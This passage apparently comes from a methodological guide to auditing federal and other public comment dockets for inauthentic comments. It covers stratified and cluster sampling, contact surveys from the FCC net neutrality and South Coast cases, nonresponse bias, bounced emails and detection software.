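Docket size shouldn't be the only criterion for an audit, since a few dozen objections seem to have influenced staff in the Bay Area. An agency that intends to cite public support or opposition as a reason for its decision has a good case for auditing even a small docket.

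### What counts as one comment

Once an agency has chosen a docket, it has to decide what counts as one item on its list. GAO's 2019 review of ten agencies found no common rule for counting comments. Two Labor Department agencies counted a letter with many signers as one comment but counted identical letters individually if they were sent separately. EPA counted each signature, so a petition with 5,000 names could be 5,000 comments there and one comment at the Labor Department agencies.

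Agencies also posted duplicates in very different ways:

- In one docket, the Medicare agency's staff entered more than 37,000 duplicates individually, with each commenter's name in the title. But they attached a copy of the same person's letter to every entry, and kept neither the other commenters' contact details nor any changes they had made to the text.
- The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division posted almost 18,000 duplicates as a single comment under one person's name. The others were inside ten attachments.
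- EPA received more than 350 sets of duplicates in one docket, 198 of them by email. It posted every comment from 45 of the emailed sets and only a sample from the other 153, depending on the format in which they had arrived. Officials needed about 55 hours to summarize what they had received and where it was.

The agencies have since published clearer policies, but GAO's follow-up notes show that these still differ. The Medicare agency says it posts all duplicates, while the Fish and Wildlife Service posts one example with the number of commenters. The Administrative Conference of the United States suggests that agencies consider posting a single example. That is sensible for people who want to read the arguments, but it doesn't give an auditor the individual names needed to draw a sample.

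A more serious problem is that an auditor who samples named comments from the public website would miss the fakes that officials have already caught, so the estimate would be too low. Three of the agencies in GAO's review may withhold a comment once they confirm that someone submitted it under a false identity. The two Labor Department agencies instead remove the name and treat the comment as anonymous.

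### Building the list

The auditor should build the list of participants from the agency's intake records, including email archives and paper. Each person named on a bulk upload or petition gets a separate row with a code for the source file. If the agency kept only a tally for a campaign, the auditor has to ask the organiser for the names or report that part of the docket as not covered.

Additional attachments usually don't need rows of their own. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on AI policy, involved a manual review of all 165 submissions with several attachments. The attachments after the first were mostly copies in another format or supporting material, such as research papers. Staff still have to open the files, since ten attachments can account for 18,000 people.

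They also have to count the names, whatever number the sender declared. A researcher who replied to Haddad and Marcum's post had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organisations. The researcher suggested accepting bulk files only from organisations that provide a tax ID, and argued that organisers would otherwise send their supporters to the website one by one, creating a bigger mess.

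The list should include comments that software can't read. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies, but only about 71 percent of those from Regulations.gov had usable text, partly because some PDFs were unreadable. If an auditor sampled only from the readable comments, a scanned handwritten letter might have no chance of selection.

The auditor first merges exact repeats from the same person and sets aside blank and openly anonymous comments. The auditor generates the public random seed only after finalizing the list and publishing a version without private details.

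### Dividing the docket into strata

A simple random sample of the whole list may include very few comments from a group that matters. For example, *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* (Marcum and Haddad 2026), an article critical of the proposal, used a language model to classify about 51,000 comments posted to the grants docket. About 94 percent opposed the rule and 6 percent, or roughly 2,900, supported it. Nearly nine in ten of the supporting comments came from a single form-letter campaign.

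A simple random sample of 683 comments from that docket would include only about 39 in support. If 20 percent of the supporting comments were inauthentic, the margin of error for that side would be about 13 percentage points. The auditor could instead treat the two sides as separate strata and draw about 245 opposing and 227 supporting comments, which would give a margin of 5 points for each side with fewer comments in total.

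A comment's position is sometimes hard to determine. McKenzie cited another analysis of the published comments, by STAT and researchers at the University of North Carolina, which found about 95 percent opposed and only 1 percent in support. An auditor who wants to report on each side should have people read the sampled comments and correct the labels. But each comment must keep the weight of the stratum it was drawn from, since that stratum determined its chance of selection.

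Other ways to divide the docket may separate authentic from inauthentic comments better:

- **Channel.** Web forms, email, paper and bulk uploads offer different opportunities for fabrication.
- **Time.** Comments that arrived in the same burst may have come from one program.
- **Text.** Software can group letters with nearly the same wording.
- **Campaign platform.** Many organisations use a website or company that helps supporters write and send comments. The American Physical Society used one for the grants rule, so membership of such a stratum is no sign of fraud.

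An agency can use these more easily than an outside researcher can. The Fish and Wildlife Service's *How We Handle Your Comments* explains that bulk downloads of its comments contain only the text and some of the personal information the commenter provided.

Grouping comments by their text is less reliable now that AI can vary the wording, a problem tax officials raised with GAO. Spangher and colleagues grouped comments with MinHash, which compares short overlapping pieces of text, and warn that deeper paraphrasing defeats it. Poor groups make a stratified sample less efficient but don't bias it, as long as every comment belongs to exactly one stratum and the auditor samples every stratum.

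### How many comments to draw from each stratum

Let *W*ₕ be stratum *h*'s share of the docket, *p*ₕ its inauthentic share and *n*ₕ the number of comments drawn from it. The estimate for the whole docket is the weighted average of the estimates for the strata:

estimated share = Σ *W*ₕ × (inauthentic comments found in *h* / *n*ₕ)

Its variance, the square of the standard error, is

Σ *W*ₕ² *S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ, where *S*ₕ = √( *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) )

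*S*ₕ measures how mixed the stratum is. It is zero if all the comments are authentic or all are fake, and highest when they are evenly split.

One more comment from stratum *h* reduces the variance by about *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ². If this gain were larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor could do better by moving a comment from the second to the first. At the best allocation the gains are therefore equal, which means that *n*ₕ is proportional to *W*ₕ*S*ₕ:

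*n*ₕ = *n* × *W*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *W*ₖ*S*ₖ

This method, called Neyman allocation after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, takes more comments from strata that are large or mixed. Suppose an auditor can investigate 600 comments from a docket of 100,000 and has rough guesses from a small pilot.

| Channel | Comments | Guessed inauthentic share | Sample | Inauthentic comments found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | 70,000 | 4% | 308 | 12 |
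| Email | 20,000 | 20% | 180 | 36 |
| Bulk upload | 10,000 | 50% | 112 | 56 |

The auditor found 104 inauthentic comments among the 600, or 17.3 percent. This is too high as an estimate for the docket, because the sample contains a disproportionate number of bulk uploads. Weighting the strata correctly gives

0.7 × 12/308 + 0.2 × 36/180 + 0.1 × 56/112 = 0.117

or 11.7 percent, with a margin of about 2.1 points. A simple random sample would need about 875 comments to do as well.

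The guesses affect only the precision of the estimate, but a bad guess can still cause a serious problem. If the auditor assumed that no web comments were fake, the formula would allocate none of the sample to them, even though they make up 70 percent of the docket. Sampling at least 59 comments from each stratum, the discovery sample size for a fake share of 5 percent, prevents this.

Neyman allocation is best for estimating the docket's overall share, but usually not for comparing its two sides. In the grants docket, the sample of 245 opponents and 227 supporters would have a margin of error of 4.7 points for the docket as a whole, compared with 3.6 for a simple random sample of the same size. The agency has to decide which estimate it needs most before drawing the sample.

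### Sampling whole batches

Investigating 50 comments uploaded in one batch usually takes less work than investigating 50 from different sources, because the auditor can contact the organiser once, ask for its sign-up records, and compare all 50 names with them. An auditor may therefore be tempted to draw a few batches at random and check every comment in them.

The problem is that comments in the same batch tend to be alike. Suppose the auditor draws *k* batches of *m* comments each. Score each comment 1 if it is inauthentic and 0 if not, so that a single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and let *r* be the correlation between two scores from the same batch. A batch total has *m* variance terms and *m*(*m* − 1) terms for pairs of comments, each *r* times as large:

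variance of a batch total = *p*(1 − *p*) × [*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*] = *m* *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

If the auditor draws only a small fraction of the batches, they are practically independent. The variance of the estimated share is then the batch variance multiplied by *k* and divided by (*km*)²:

*p*(1 − *p*) / (*km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The first part is the variance for a simple random sample of *km* comments. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which shows how much the variance grows because the auditor sampled in batches.

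Suppose 20 percent of a docket is inauthentic and the auditor checks 12 batches of 50, or 600 comments.

| Correlation within batches | Design effect | Equivalent simple random sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 3.2 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 102 | 7.8 points |
| 1 | 50 | 12 | 23 points |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by five-sixths. The last row applies when one operator made each batch, so each is entirely authentic or entirely fake. The 600 investigations then give the auditor only 12 independent observations. The margin in that row is rough because 12 is too few for the usual formula. If one comment in five is fake, there is a 7 percent chance that all 12 batches are authentic and the auditor finds no fakes. With 600 comments drawn individually from the whole docket, that chance would be practically zero.

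The batches in the docket do no harm if the auditor draws comments individually. The design effect comes from drawing them together.

A compromise is to draw more batches and check only a few comments in each. If adding a batch costs *C* times as much as checking one more comment within it, the most efficient number to check per batch is about

√( *C* × (1 − *r*)/*r* )

With *C* = 5, this is about 7 when *r* = 0.1 and about 2 when *r* = 0.5. If every batch were all authentic or all fake, one comment from each would be enough, but a campaign could mix real and fake comments in the same batch, as Michigan's forgers did with signatures.

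When batches vary widely in size, a random sample of them can also miss the largest. Spangher and colleagues sorted 10.79 million Regulations.gov comments into 7.94 million groups, of which 98.7 percent contained a single comment. But 424 groups, each with at least 1,000 comments, held a fifth of the total, and the largest had about 98,000. An auditor who drew 600 of the 7.94 million groups with equal probability would miss all 424 large ones about 97 percent of the time. The auditor can avoid this by drawing groups with probability proportional to their size, as in monetary-unit sampling, or by putting the largest groups in their own strata and sampling from every stratum.

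### Small campaigns in a large docket

A sample that is accurate for the whole docket can miss a small campaign. Suppose a docket about a proposed mine has 100,000 comments, including 400 letters from people who say they live next to the site, and someone fabricated half of those letters. A simple random sample of 600 comments would include 1.2 of the 200 fakes on average, and none about 30 percent of the time.

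Suppose a docket of 100,000 comments includes 400 letters signed as coming from neighbours, and 200 of them are fake. Those fakes barely affect the estimate for the whole docket, because they are only 0.2 percent of it. But the agency might reasonably give the neighbours' letters special attention, and half of them are fake. If the auditor makes those 400 letters a separate stratum and draws 60 at random, the sample will contain about 30 fakes. To do this, the auditor must know beforehand that the neighbours matter, and software that groups letters by wording won't necessarily pick out their letters.

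Small campaigns may also differ politically from large ones. Brookings' *More than spam lobbying the EPA through public comment campaigns* describes a campaign of 254,008 comments on a climate rule, sponsored by one environmental group. Industry campaigns tended to be much smaller and were less likely to name a sponsor, often giving only a description such as "I am a poultry producer". These differences don't imply that either kind was fabricated. A docket-wide sample would include many letters from the environmental campaign and perhaps none from a small industry one, so an agency that wants to scrutinise both equally has to sample them separately.

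## Asking the named commenters whether they commented

The obvious way to check a sampled comment is to ask the person named on it whether they submitted it. Newspaper reporters, volunteers, GAO and an air quality agency have all tried this. The people who replied mostly gave clear answers. But many people don't reply, and they may be more or less likely to have commented than those who do.

### Two surveys before the FCC's vote

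In late 2017, as the FCC prepared to repeal its net neutrality rules, The Wall Street Journal sent surveys to nearly a million people whose names were on comments, mostly from the FCC's docket. Nearly 7,800 replied that the comments were fake, according to the Journal article quoted in MacDailyNews' *Millions of people post ‘net neutrality’ comments on FCC docket* (2017). That is 0.8 percent of the people contacted, but the other 99.2 percent of comments can't all be assumed authentic, because people who didn't reply haven't confirmed that they commented.

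The Journal and a research firm, Mercury Analytics, also examined 818,000 identical comments supporting repeal. In a random sample of 2,757 people whose email addresses appeared on those comments, 72 percent said they had nothing to do with them. The 2,757 are presumably the people who answered, since an email survey would be unlikely to get denials from 72 percent of everyone contacted. If so, the sampling margin is 1.7 percentage points. The 72 percent applies only to this form letter, which made up less than 4 percent of the docket.

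The same two organisations surveyed people named as commenters on the Labor Department's fiduciary rule, which concerned financial advisers' duties to people saving for retirement. They started with more than 3,100 comments that criticised the rule and seemed to come from people without ties to industry or consumer groups. They contacted 345 of the people named and got 50 replies, ThinkAdvisor reported. Twenty of the 50, or 40 percent, said they had never sent a comment. The survey covered only critical comments, so it can't show whether supportive ones were any more authentic.

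Volunteers at the Startup Policy Lab in San Francisco ran a separate survey, asking FCC commenters who had given an email address whether they had submitted the comment, and tabulated the answers by campaign. Their data lead, Jeff Kao, published preliminary charts in HackerNoon's *We are uncovering more fake pro-repeal net neutrality comments* a few days before the FCC's vote on December 14. He described a "stark divide" between the campaigns for and against repeal, with far more signs of fakery on the repeal side. He warned that the charts came without a detailed account of the methods and assumptions.

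Kao's results by campaign are more useful than a single figure for the docket because they separate genuine form letters from fabricated ones. Education Week's *Tide of Comments to FCC Favored Net* (2018) noted that, according to Kao's research, many people named on interest groups' form letters had acted to submit them.

The divide between the two sides calls for more caution, because only real people can deny a comment. The industry's campaign for repeal had used real people's names, while the student who filed 7.7 million comments for net neutrality had made his up. A contact survey can therefore make one side look worse simply because its fabricators stole identities instead of inventing them. Kao noticed that the spam for net neutrality seemed less planned and didn't involve obtaining other people's identities.

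### GAO's survey of ten agencies

The largest official survey began in June 2019. GAO (2019) announced that it was emailing more than 10,000 people about comments on rules that ten agencies had proposed, with comment periods between 2013 and 2017. It had picked the comments at random, and asked two questions to establish whether the person had submitted the comment. GAO also set up a web page about the survey. Publicizing it was sensible because people could easily mistake an unexpected government email about a years-old comment for a scam.

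GAO estimated that, depending on the agency, 48 to 87 percent of commenters with email addresses would confirm their comments and 5 to 30 percent had not made them. The margins of error were 9 percentage points or less.

Those margins cover only sampling error. GAO's summary gives no response rates, but the margins allow a rough guess. A 9-point margin on an evenly split question corresponds to about 119 replies from a simple random sample. If GAO contacted about 1,000 people per agency, the agency with the widest margin may have had a response rate of around 12 percent. The true rate could be quite different, since GAO may have contacted different numbers of people at each agency or weighted the answers.

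GAO could email only people who had given an email address, and at eight of the ten agencies most comments didn't include one. The missing addresses could create more uncertainty than sampling error does. Suppose 40 percent of a docket's comments have email addresses, and the auditor establishes that exactly 10 percent of those are inauthentic. The share for the whole docket could still be anywhere from 4 percent, if all the comments without addresses are authentic, to 64 percent, if none are. People who fabricate comments can choose whether to fill in an optional field, so an auditor has no good reason to assume that the inauthentic share is the same in both groups.

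The FCC result is the most interesting because investigators later examined nearly all of that docket. Seto Bagdoyan, the official in charge of the survey, said in GAO's podcast *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021) that 63 percent of respondents confirmed their net neutrality comments, 24 percent denied them and 13 percent didn't recall. But the New York Attorney General found that about 81 percent of the comments were fake.

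Invented participants explain part of the gap. Without the student's comments and the 1.6 million others under fake names, the docket has about 8.5 million misattributed comments and 4.2 million that investigators didn't tie to any fabricator. If everyone named on those had been equally likely to have an email address on file and to answer, about 67 percent of those who answered would have denied commenting. GAO's ratio of 24 denials to 63 confirmations would require the people whose names the industry campaign had used to answer only about a fifth as often as the real commenters. Some of the difference may come from missing or false email addresses. Either way, a properly drawn random sample with a respectable margin of error produced a denial rate less than a third of the share of fake comments that investigators found.

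### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District in Southern California tried the same approach on a much smaller scale after it received more than 20,000 emails in 2025 opposing its proposed appliance rules. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. Staff had worked on them for nearly two years and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

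Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, used the advocacy company CiviClick to organise the opposing emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had approached more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, the total would require messages from at most about 4 percent of them, which isn't obviously implausible.

Staff became suspicious anyway. The agency usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. One email thanked its executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Canary Media reported that several messages seemed to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. The mistake in the email shows only that somebody was careless. The shared address is weak evidence of fabrication, because a platform that sends letters for its users might send them all from one account.

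The agency's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 people named on the emails to ask whether they had submitted a comment or authorised someone else to send one, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency decided it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch from so few answers.

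After its 7–5 vote against the rules, the board voted 7–4 to consider less strict options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But the local US attorney had also threatened a legal challenge, and Klink said that almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules. Even a perfect estimate of how many emails were inauthentic wouldn't show how the board would have voted without them.

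Clevinger has since denied that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed it offers AI tools to clients. His denial doesn't show whether the named residents had agreed to send the letters.

Advocates wanted prosecutors to find out who had funded the campaign and whose identities it had used without consent, according to California Environmental Voters' *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*. State lawmakers made a similar request in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). Canary Media reported that month that no formal investigation had begun. Nastri told the board that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" way to check the emails and a secure portal for future comments.

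### What three denials out of five can show

Three denials out of five is 60 percent, but the usual margin-of-error formula is useless for a sample this small. It gives an interval of 17 to 103 percent.

An exact interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the share *p* at which three or more denials among five answers would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025

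The lower limit is about 0.15. The upper limit, at which three or fewer denials would happen 2.5 percent of the time, is about 0.95. So if the five people who answered were a random sample of everyone named on the emails, the inauthentic share would be between 15 and 95 percent.

They probably weren't a random sample. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Canary Media reported that staff had picked the 172 at random, and those who answered chose themselves. To see how much the silence could matter, an auditor can calculate worst-case bounds. If *n* people were contacted, *d* denied the comment and *u* never answered, the inauthentic share among those *n* is at least *d*/*n*, which assumes that every silent person really commented, and at most (*d* + *u*)/*n*, which assumes that none of them did. For the South Coast emails these are

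3/172 = 1.7 percent, and (3 + 167)/172 = 98.8 percent.

These bounds assume only that the five answers were true. The gap between them always equals the share of people who didn't answer, here 97 percent, so a larger sample with the same reply rate wouldn't narrow it. For the Labor Department survey, the bounds are 5.8 and 91.3 percent, while the exact interval, which ignores the people who didn't answer, runs only from about 26 to 55 percent.

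The original sample was large enough. If all 172 people had been picked at random and had answered, the margin of error would have been about 7 points. Getting 683 answers at the same reply rate would have required about 23,500 messages, more than the campaign's reported total of just over 20,000 emails.

Still, the three denials justify suspicion. If only 5 percent of the emails were misattributed and the people who answered were typical, the chance of three or more denials among five answers would be about 1 in 860. But someone who learns that a stranger has used her name may be much more likely to reply than someone who remembers clicking a button. If impersonated people were ten times as likely to answer, the chance would be 23 percent. The agency was right to draw no conclusion about the batch and to want a better check.

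### When impersonated people answer less often

Nonresponse can also bias the estimate downward, because people who never commented may delete the email if they have no idea what it is about. Suppose an auditor contacts 1,000 people, of whom 400 were impersonated and 600 really commented. If 5 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second reply, the auditor gets 20 denials and 90 confirmations. The apparent inauthentic share is 20/110, or about 18 percent, when the true share is 40 percent.

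In general, if *q* is the true share, *a* the reply rate of impersonated people and *b* the reply rate of real commenters, then

apparent share = *qa* / ( *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* )

The calculation is easier to reverse with odds, meaning the number of inauthentic comments for each authentic one. The true odds are the apparent odds multiplied by *b*/*a*. In the example, the apparent odds are 20 to 90 and *b*/*a* is 3, so the true odds are 60 to 90, which means 40 percent of the comments are inauthentic.

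The bias depends only on the ratio of the two reply rates. If both groups replied at 5 percent, the auditor would have fewer answers but no bias. The table gives the true share of fabricated comments implied by several denial rates, depending on how much more often real commenters answer.

| Denials among replies | Half as often | Equally often | 3 times as often | 10 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
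| 5% | 3% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 56% | 81% |
| 40% | 25% | 40% | 67% | 87% |
| 72% | 56% | 72% | 89% | 96% |

The 5 and 30 percent rows correspond roughly to GAO's lowest and highest agencies, the 40 percent row to the Labor Department survey, and the last row to the Journal's FCC letter. The Journal's finding is the most robust, because even if real commenters had answered only half as often as impersonated people, most of those comments would have been misattributed. GAO's 5 percent agency might have had a minor problem or a serious one.

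Survey statisticians describe the same bias as a correlation between a person's tendency to respond and the outcome that the survey measures. *Project Design Document*, which concerns nonresponse in the federal American Housing Survey, uses this definition. The bias equals the covariance between the reply rate and the outcome, divided by the average reply rate. In the example, the covariance is −0.024 and the average reply rate is 0.11, so the bias is −0.22, which lowers the estimate from 40 percent to 18 percent. Because of the division, the same covariance produces ten times as much bias at a reply rate of 7 percent as at 70 percent. The housing survey got responses from about 73 percent of its sampled households in 2019, and its staff still worried about the households that did not respond.

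Kao charted response and bounce rates by campaign and reported a "huge discrepancy in response rates". An auditor who pools such campaigns gives too much weight to those whose members are more likely to answer email. The auditor can correct for this by treating each campaign as a stratum and weighting it by its share of the docket. This doesn't help if, within the same campaign, people who commented and people who were impersonated answer at different rates.

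An agency could find out how often real commenters reply by sending the same email to people it knows are real, such as those who commented online and also testified in person. If 15 percent of them reply, 1,000 authentic comments should produce about 150 confirmations. In the example the auditor got 90, which suggests that 60 percent of the comments were authentic. This method gives the right answer without using the denials, so it also works for invented participants, who can't deny anything.

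However, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed reply rate. South Coast got two confirmations from 172 people. That suggests about 92 percent of the emails were inauthentic if real commenters reply 15 percent of the time, 61 percent if they reply 3 percent of the time, and close to zero if they reply just over 1 percent of the time. With only two confirmations, each of these figures is also very uncertain. People who testify at hearings are probably more eager to answer than people who clicked a button on a campaign website, so using their reply rate as the benchmark would tend to exaggerate the inauthentic share.

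### Bounced messages

An undelivered email is better evidence of fabrication than an unanswered one, because a fabricator who makes up a name often makes up an address too. But real people also change jobs, close accounts and mistype their addresses. GAO wrote to people about two to six years after they had supposedly commented, by which time many genuine addresses would have stopped working.

How strongly a bounce suggests an invented participant depends on how often messages to invented participants bounce compared with messages to everyone else. Suppose 20 percent of the participants in a docket are invented, and 60 percent of messages to them bounce, compared with 10 percent of messages to everyone else. If the auditor writes to 1,000 participants, 120 of the bounces will come from invented participants and 80 from other people. A bounce therefore raises the probability that a participant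 is invented from 20 to 60 percent. That is a good reason to investigate further, but an auditor who counted all 200 bounces as fakes would be wrong about 80 of them.

An auditor should record bounced emails separately from unanswered ones, and distinguish addresses that don't exist from full mailboxes and messages that a server refused. A message can also land in a spam folder without bouncing, particularly when an agency sends thousands of near-identical emails at once. Some bounces are the agency's own fault, for example if staff miscopied the address from a paper letter.

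A reply isn't always from the named person either, since a fabricator who controls the inbox can confirm the comment.

### Forgetting, wording and consent

Bagdoyan attributed the 13 percent of "don't recall" answers partly to the time that had passed. An auditor has to decide beforehand how to count these answers. In GAO's FCC results, the share of denials is 24 percent if these answers count as confirmations, 28 percent if they are excluded, and 37 percent if they count as denials.

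People who forgot that they commented and answer "no" are a harder problem, because their comments look fake. At the agency in GAO's survey where about 5 percent denied their comments, false denials can't have been much more than 5 percent of the answers, even if every comment was authentic. Unless other agencies' commenters were far more forgetful, most of the denials at the agencies with rates of 24 or 30 percent were probably true. An agency that surveys people within a few weeks and includes the text of the comment should have less trouble with memory.

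The wording of the question can matter even more. GAO asked whether people had submitted the comment, while South Coast asked whether they had submitted it or authorised someone else to. Suppose a woman gets a text message from a campaign and taps "send a letter to the board" without ever reading the letter. She could honestly answer no to "Did you write this?" and yes to "Did you agree to have a message sent in your name?" An auditor who asked the first question would count her authentic comment as fake.

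The Journal's respondents said they had "nothing to do with" the comments, which is a much stronger denial than saying they hadn't written one. South Coast also asked a good question, because campaigns like CiviClick's are designed to make sending a letter easy, and people may not think of tapping a button as writing to the government.

An auditor could show the person the comment, with its date and the name of the proposal, and ask:

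1. Did you send this, or agree that someone could send it for you?
2. If so, how did you agree (on a website, by phone, by signing a petition, through an organisation you belong to)?
3. If not, had you heard of the proposal before this message?

The auditor can check the answer to the second question with the campaign. If the person says she signed up on a website, the organiser should have a record from around the time she signed up, and a missing record would cast doubt on her memory or on the organiser. Neither the question nor the covering email should suggest that the comment is suspicious, because some people will deny a real comment if they think they are in trouble.

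Consent is sometimes unclear even when everyone tells the truth. A member who gave her union general permission to sign letters for her has arguably authorised a comment it files in her name. A person who entered a sweepstake whose small print allowed "partners" to contact officials in his name arguably hasn't, since he had no idea what the partners would say. The auditor has to write down a rule for such cases before seeing which side of the issue the comments support. A person may also claim a comment because she agrees with it, although she had never heard of it when it was filed, and her later agreement doesn't make it authentic.

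Agencies told GAO that probing into identities could discourage people from commenting. This is a serious objection to demanding identification from everyone, but a weaker one to asking several hundred people out of many thousands a short, voluntary question. If commenters have reason to fear the agency, it would be wise to have an independent office send the emails.

### Pursuing a random part of the silent group

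Sending reminders to everyone is cheap and usually brings in some more answers, but the auditor still doesn't know who makes up the smaller group that remains silent. In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published a better method. They proposed sending a cheap questionnaire to a large sample, drawing a random subsample of the people who didn't answer, and then doing whatever it took to get answers from that subsample, which in their case meant personal interviews. The auditor can then concentrate on a few people who represent everyone who didn't answer.

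Take the earlier example of 1,000 people, with 20 denials, 90 confirmations and 890 silences. The auditor draws one in five of the silent people, or 178, and pursues each of them by phone, letter and visit. Since 380 of the 890 were impersonated, about 76 of the 178 will turn out to have been. Each of them stands for five silent people, so the estimate is

(20 + 5 × 76) / 1,000 = 40 percent,

which is the true share. The email survey alone gave 18 percent. The correction works whatever made people stay silent, because the auditor chose the 178 at random and didn't leave it to them to come forward.

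The price is some extra sampling error. If the auditor pursues one in *k* of the silent people, the variance of the estimate is

*S*²/*n* + *W*(*k* − 1)*S*₂²/*n*

where *W* is the silent share of the sample, and *S*² and *S*₂² are *p*(1 − *p*) for the whole docket and for the silent group. The first part is the ordinary variance with *n* complete answers, and the second comes from examining only some of the silent people. It disappears when *k* is 1, because the auditor then pursues them all. In the example the two parts are 0.00024 and 0.00087, so the margin of error is 6.5 points, compared with 3 points if everybody had answered. An unbiased estimate of 40 percent, give or take 6.5 points, is much more useful than a biased 18 percent with a margin of about 7.

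The best value of *k* depends on the cost of pursuit. If the silent group is about as mixed as the docket as a whole, the most efficient choice is roughly

*k* = √(reply rate × cost of pursuing one person / cost of emailing one person)

where the cost of emailing includes handling the replies. If pursuit costs 100 times as much as an email and 11 percent of people reply, *k* is about 3.3. At South Coast's reply rate of 3 percent it is about 1.7, so the auditor should pursue more than half of the silent people. When almost nobody answers email, the emails add little information, and the auditor does better to start with a smaller sample and pursue most of it.

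The method requires a verdict on every comment in the subsample, even when the named person doesn't reply. If the person was invented, an investigator can sometimes establish that they don't exist. One of the 818,000 identical FCC comments came from "Elzor The Blarghmaster" of 9632 Elm Road in Maywood, Illinois. The Journal quoted a postal carrier there who said that no such address could be found. If the fabricator had used a plausible name and a real street, the investigator would have had to check who lived there. For comments that arrived through a campaign, the organiser's sign-up records may be enough to decide whether a comment is genuine.

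Some cases will remain unresolved even after this follow-up. Suppose the auditor follows up with the 178 people and establishes that 60 were impersonated and 82 really commented, but can't resolve the other 36. Those 36 represent 180 of the original 1,000. The inauthentic share is then at least (20 + 5 × 60)/1,000, or 32 percent, and at most 50 percent, before any allowance for sampling error. The same calculation using only the emails gives a range of 2 to 91 percent.

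## Estimating the share with detectors that make mistakes

Contacting commenters takes weeks, and many never answer. Software can score every comment in a docket within hours without anyone's cooperation, but it flags some authentic comments and misses some inauthentic ones. Its sensitivity is the fraction of inauthentic comments that it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of authentic comments that it leaves unflagged. An auditor who knows both rates can get a good estimate of the inauthentic share from a mediocre detector. Usually the auditor has to estimate the rates too, and a wrong figure for specificity can easily halve or double the result.

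### What the signals measure

Text-similarity software finds comments that probably share a source, but these may come from real people, who often sign a campaign's letter. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reported that 26 percent of individual vapers' submissions to an Australian consultation on vaping reforms contained text from an industry campaign's template, but real vapers could have sent all of these.

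People with the same grievance may also write similar comments without using a template. *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026) applied similarity analysis to a consultation in which the researchers suspected industry influence. An opinion piece in The Critic on an EU vape tax argued that 18,480 responses can be explained without a conspiracy, because the tax would affect tens of millions of people.

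Newer software can compare meaning as well as wording. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Those rates are good for a few hundred pairs, but a docket of 100,000 comments contains about 5 billion. If the classifier wrongly matched 3.2 percent of them, as it did with the dissimilar pairs in the test, it would produce about 160 million false matches.

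Timing can reveal automation. *Attack of the bots* describes an online survey of men who have sex with men that got 13 responses in six months. After the link appeared on social media, more than 500 arrived in one hour. Many of the new answers were illogical, and 24 respondents answered a question about their feelings in identical words. The burst alone would have been weaker evidence of automation, because a campaign that emails its real supporters also produces one.

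An IP address identifies an internet connection. Thousands of comments from one address suggest a single operator, but a university or campaign platform can also send many people's comments through the same connection.

Identity matching tests whether a name and address belong to a real person. It can expose invented participants, but not comments misattributed to real people. It also requires an agency to collect names and addresses. An Irish vaping consultation that closed in January 2024 received 15,821 responses. According to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024), the department couldn't identify any as fraudulent because it had collected no identifying information. It accepted people as residents of Ireland if they ticked a box saying they were.

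### The British vaping consultation

In October 2023, the British government asked the public about its plans to ban tobacco sales to anyone born in 2009 or later and to restrict vapes. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the Department of Health and Social Care "unambiguously" identified 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, as submissions by bots. Staff analysed the remaining 27,921.

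DHSC flagged responses whose data didn't fit the "survey flow", the path people take through the form when they fill it in by hand. Many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a few IP addresses.

The public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore obtained more details through a freedom of information request and published them in the journal Tobacco Control in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives a full account of their paper. The consultation had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of the industry's arguments. All but two of the flagged responses answered only three of them, and none contained free text. More than 99.9 percent opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and nearly all listed social media as where the respondent had heard about the consultation.

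If DHSC had counted every response, 81.3 percent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the responses it accepted, 79.6 percent supported them. The government excluded the flagged responses and went ahead with a ban on disposable vapes.

Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the flags. DHSC has never disclosed its exact detection methods. It refused a request for all the responses because of the cost, then withheld metadata and demographic details under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released only the answers.

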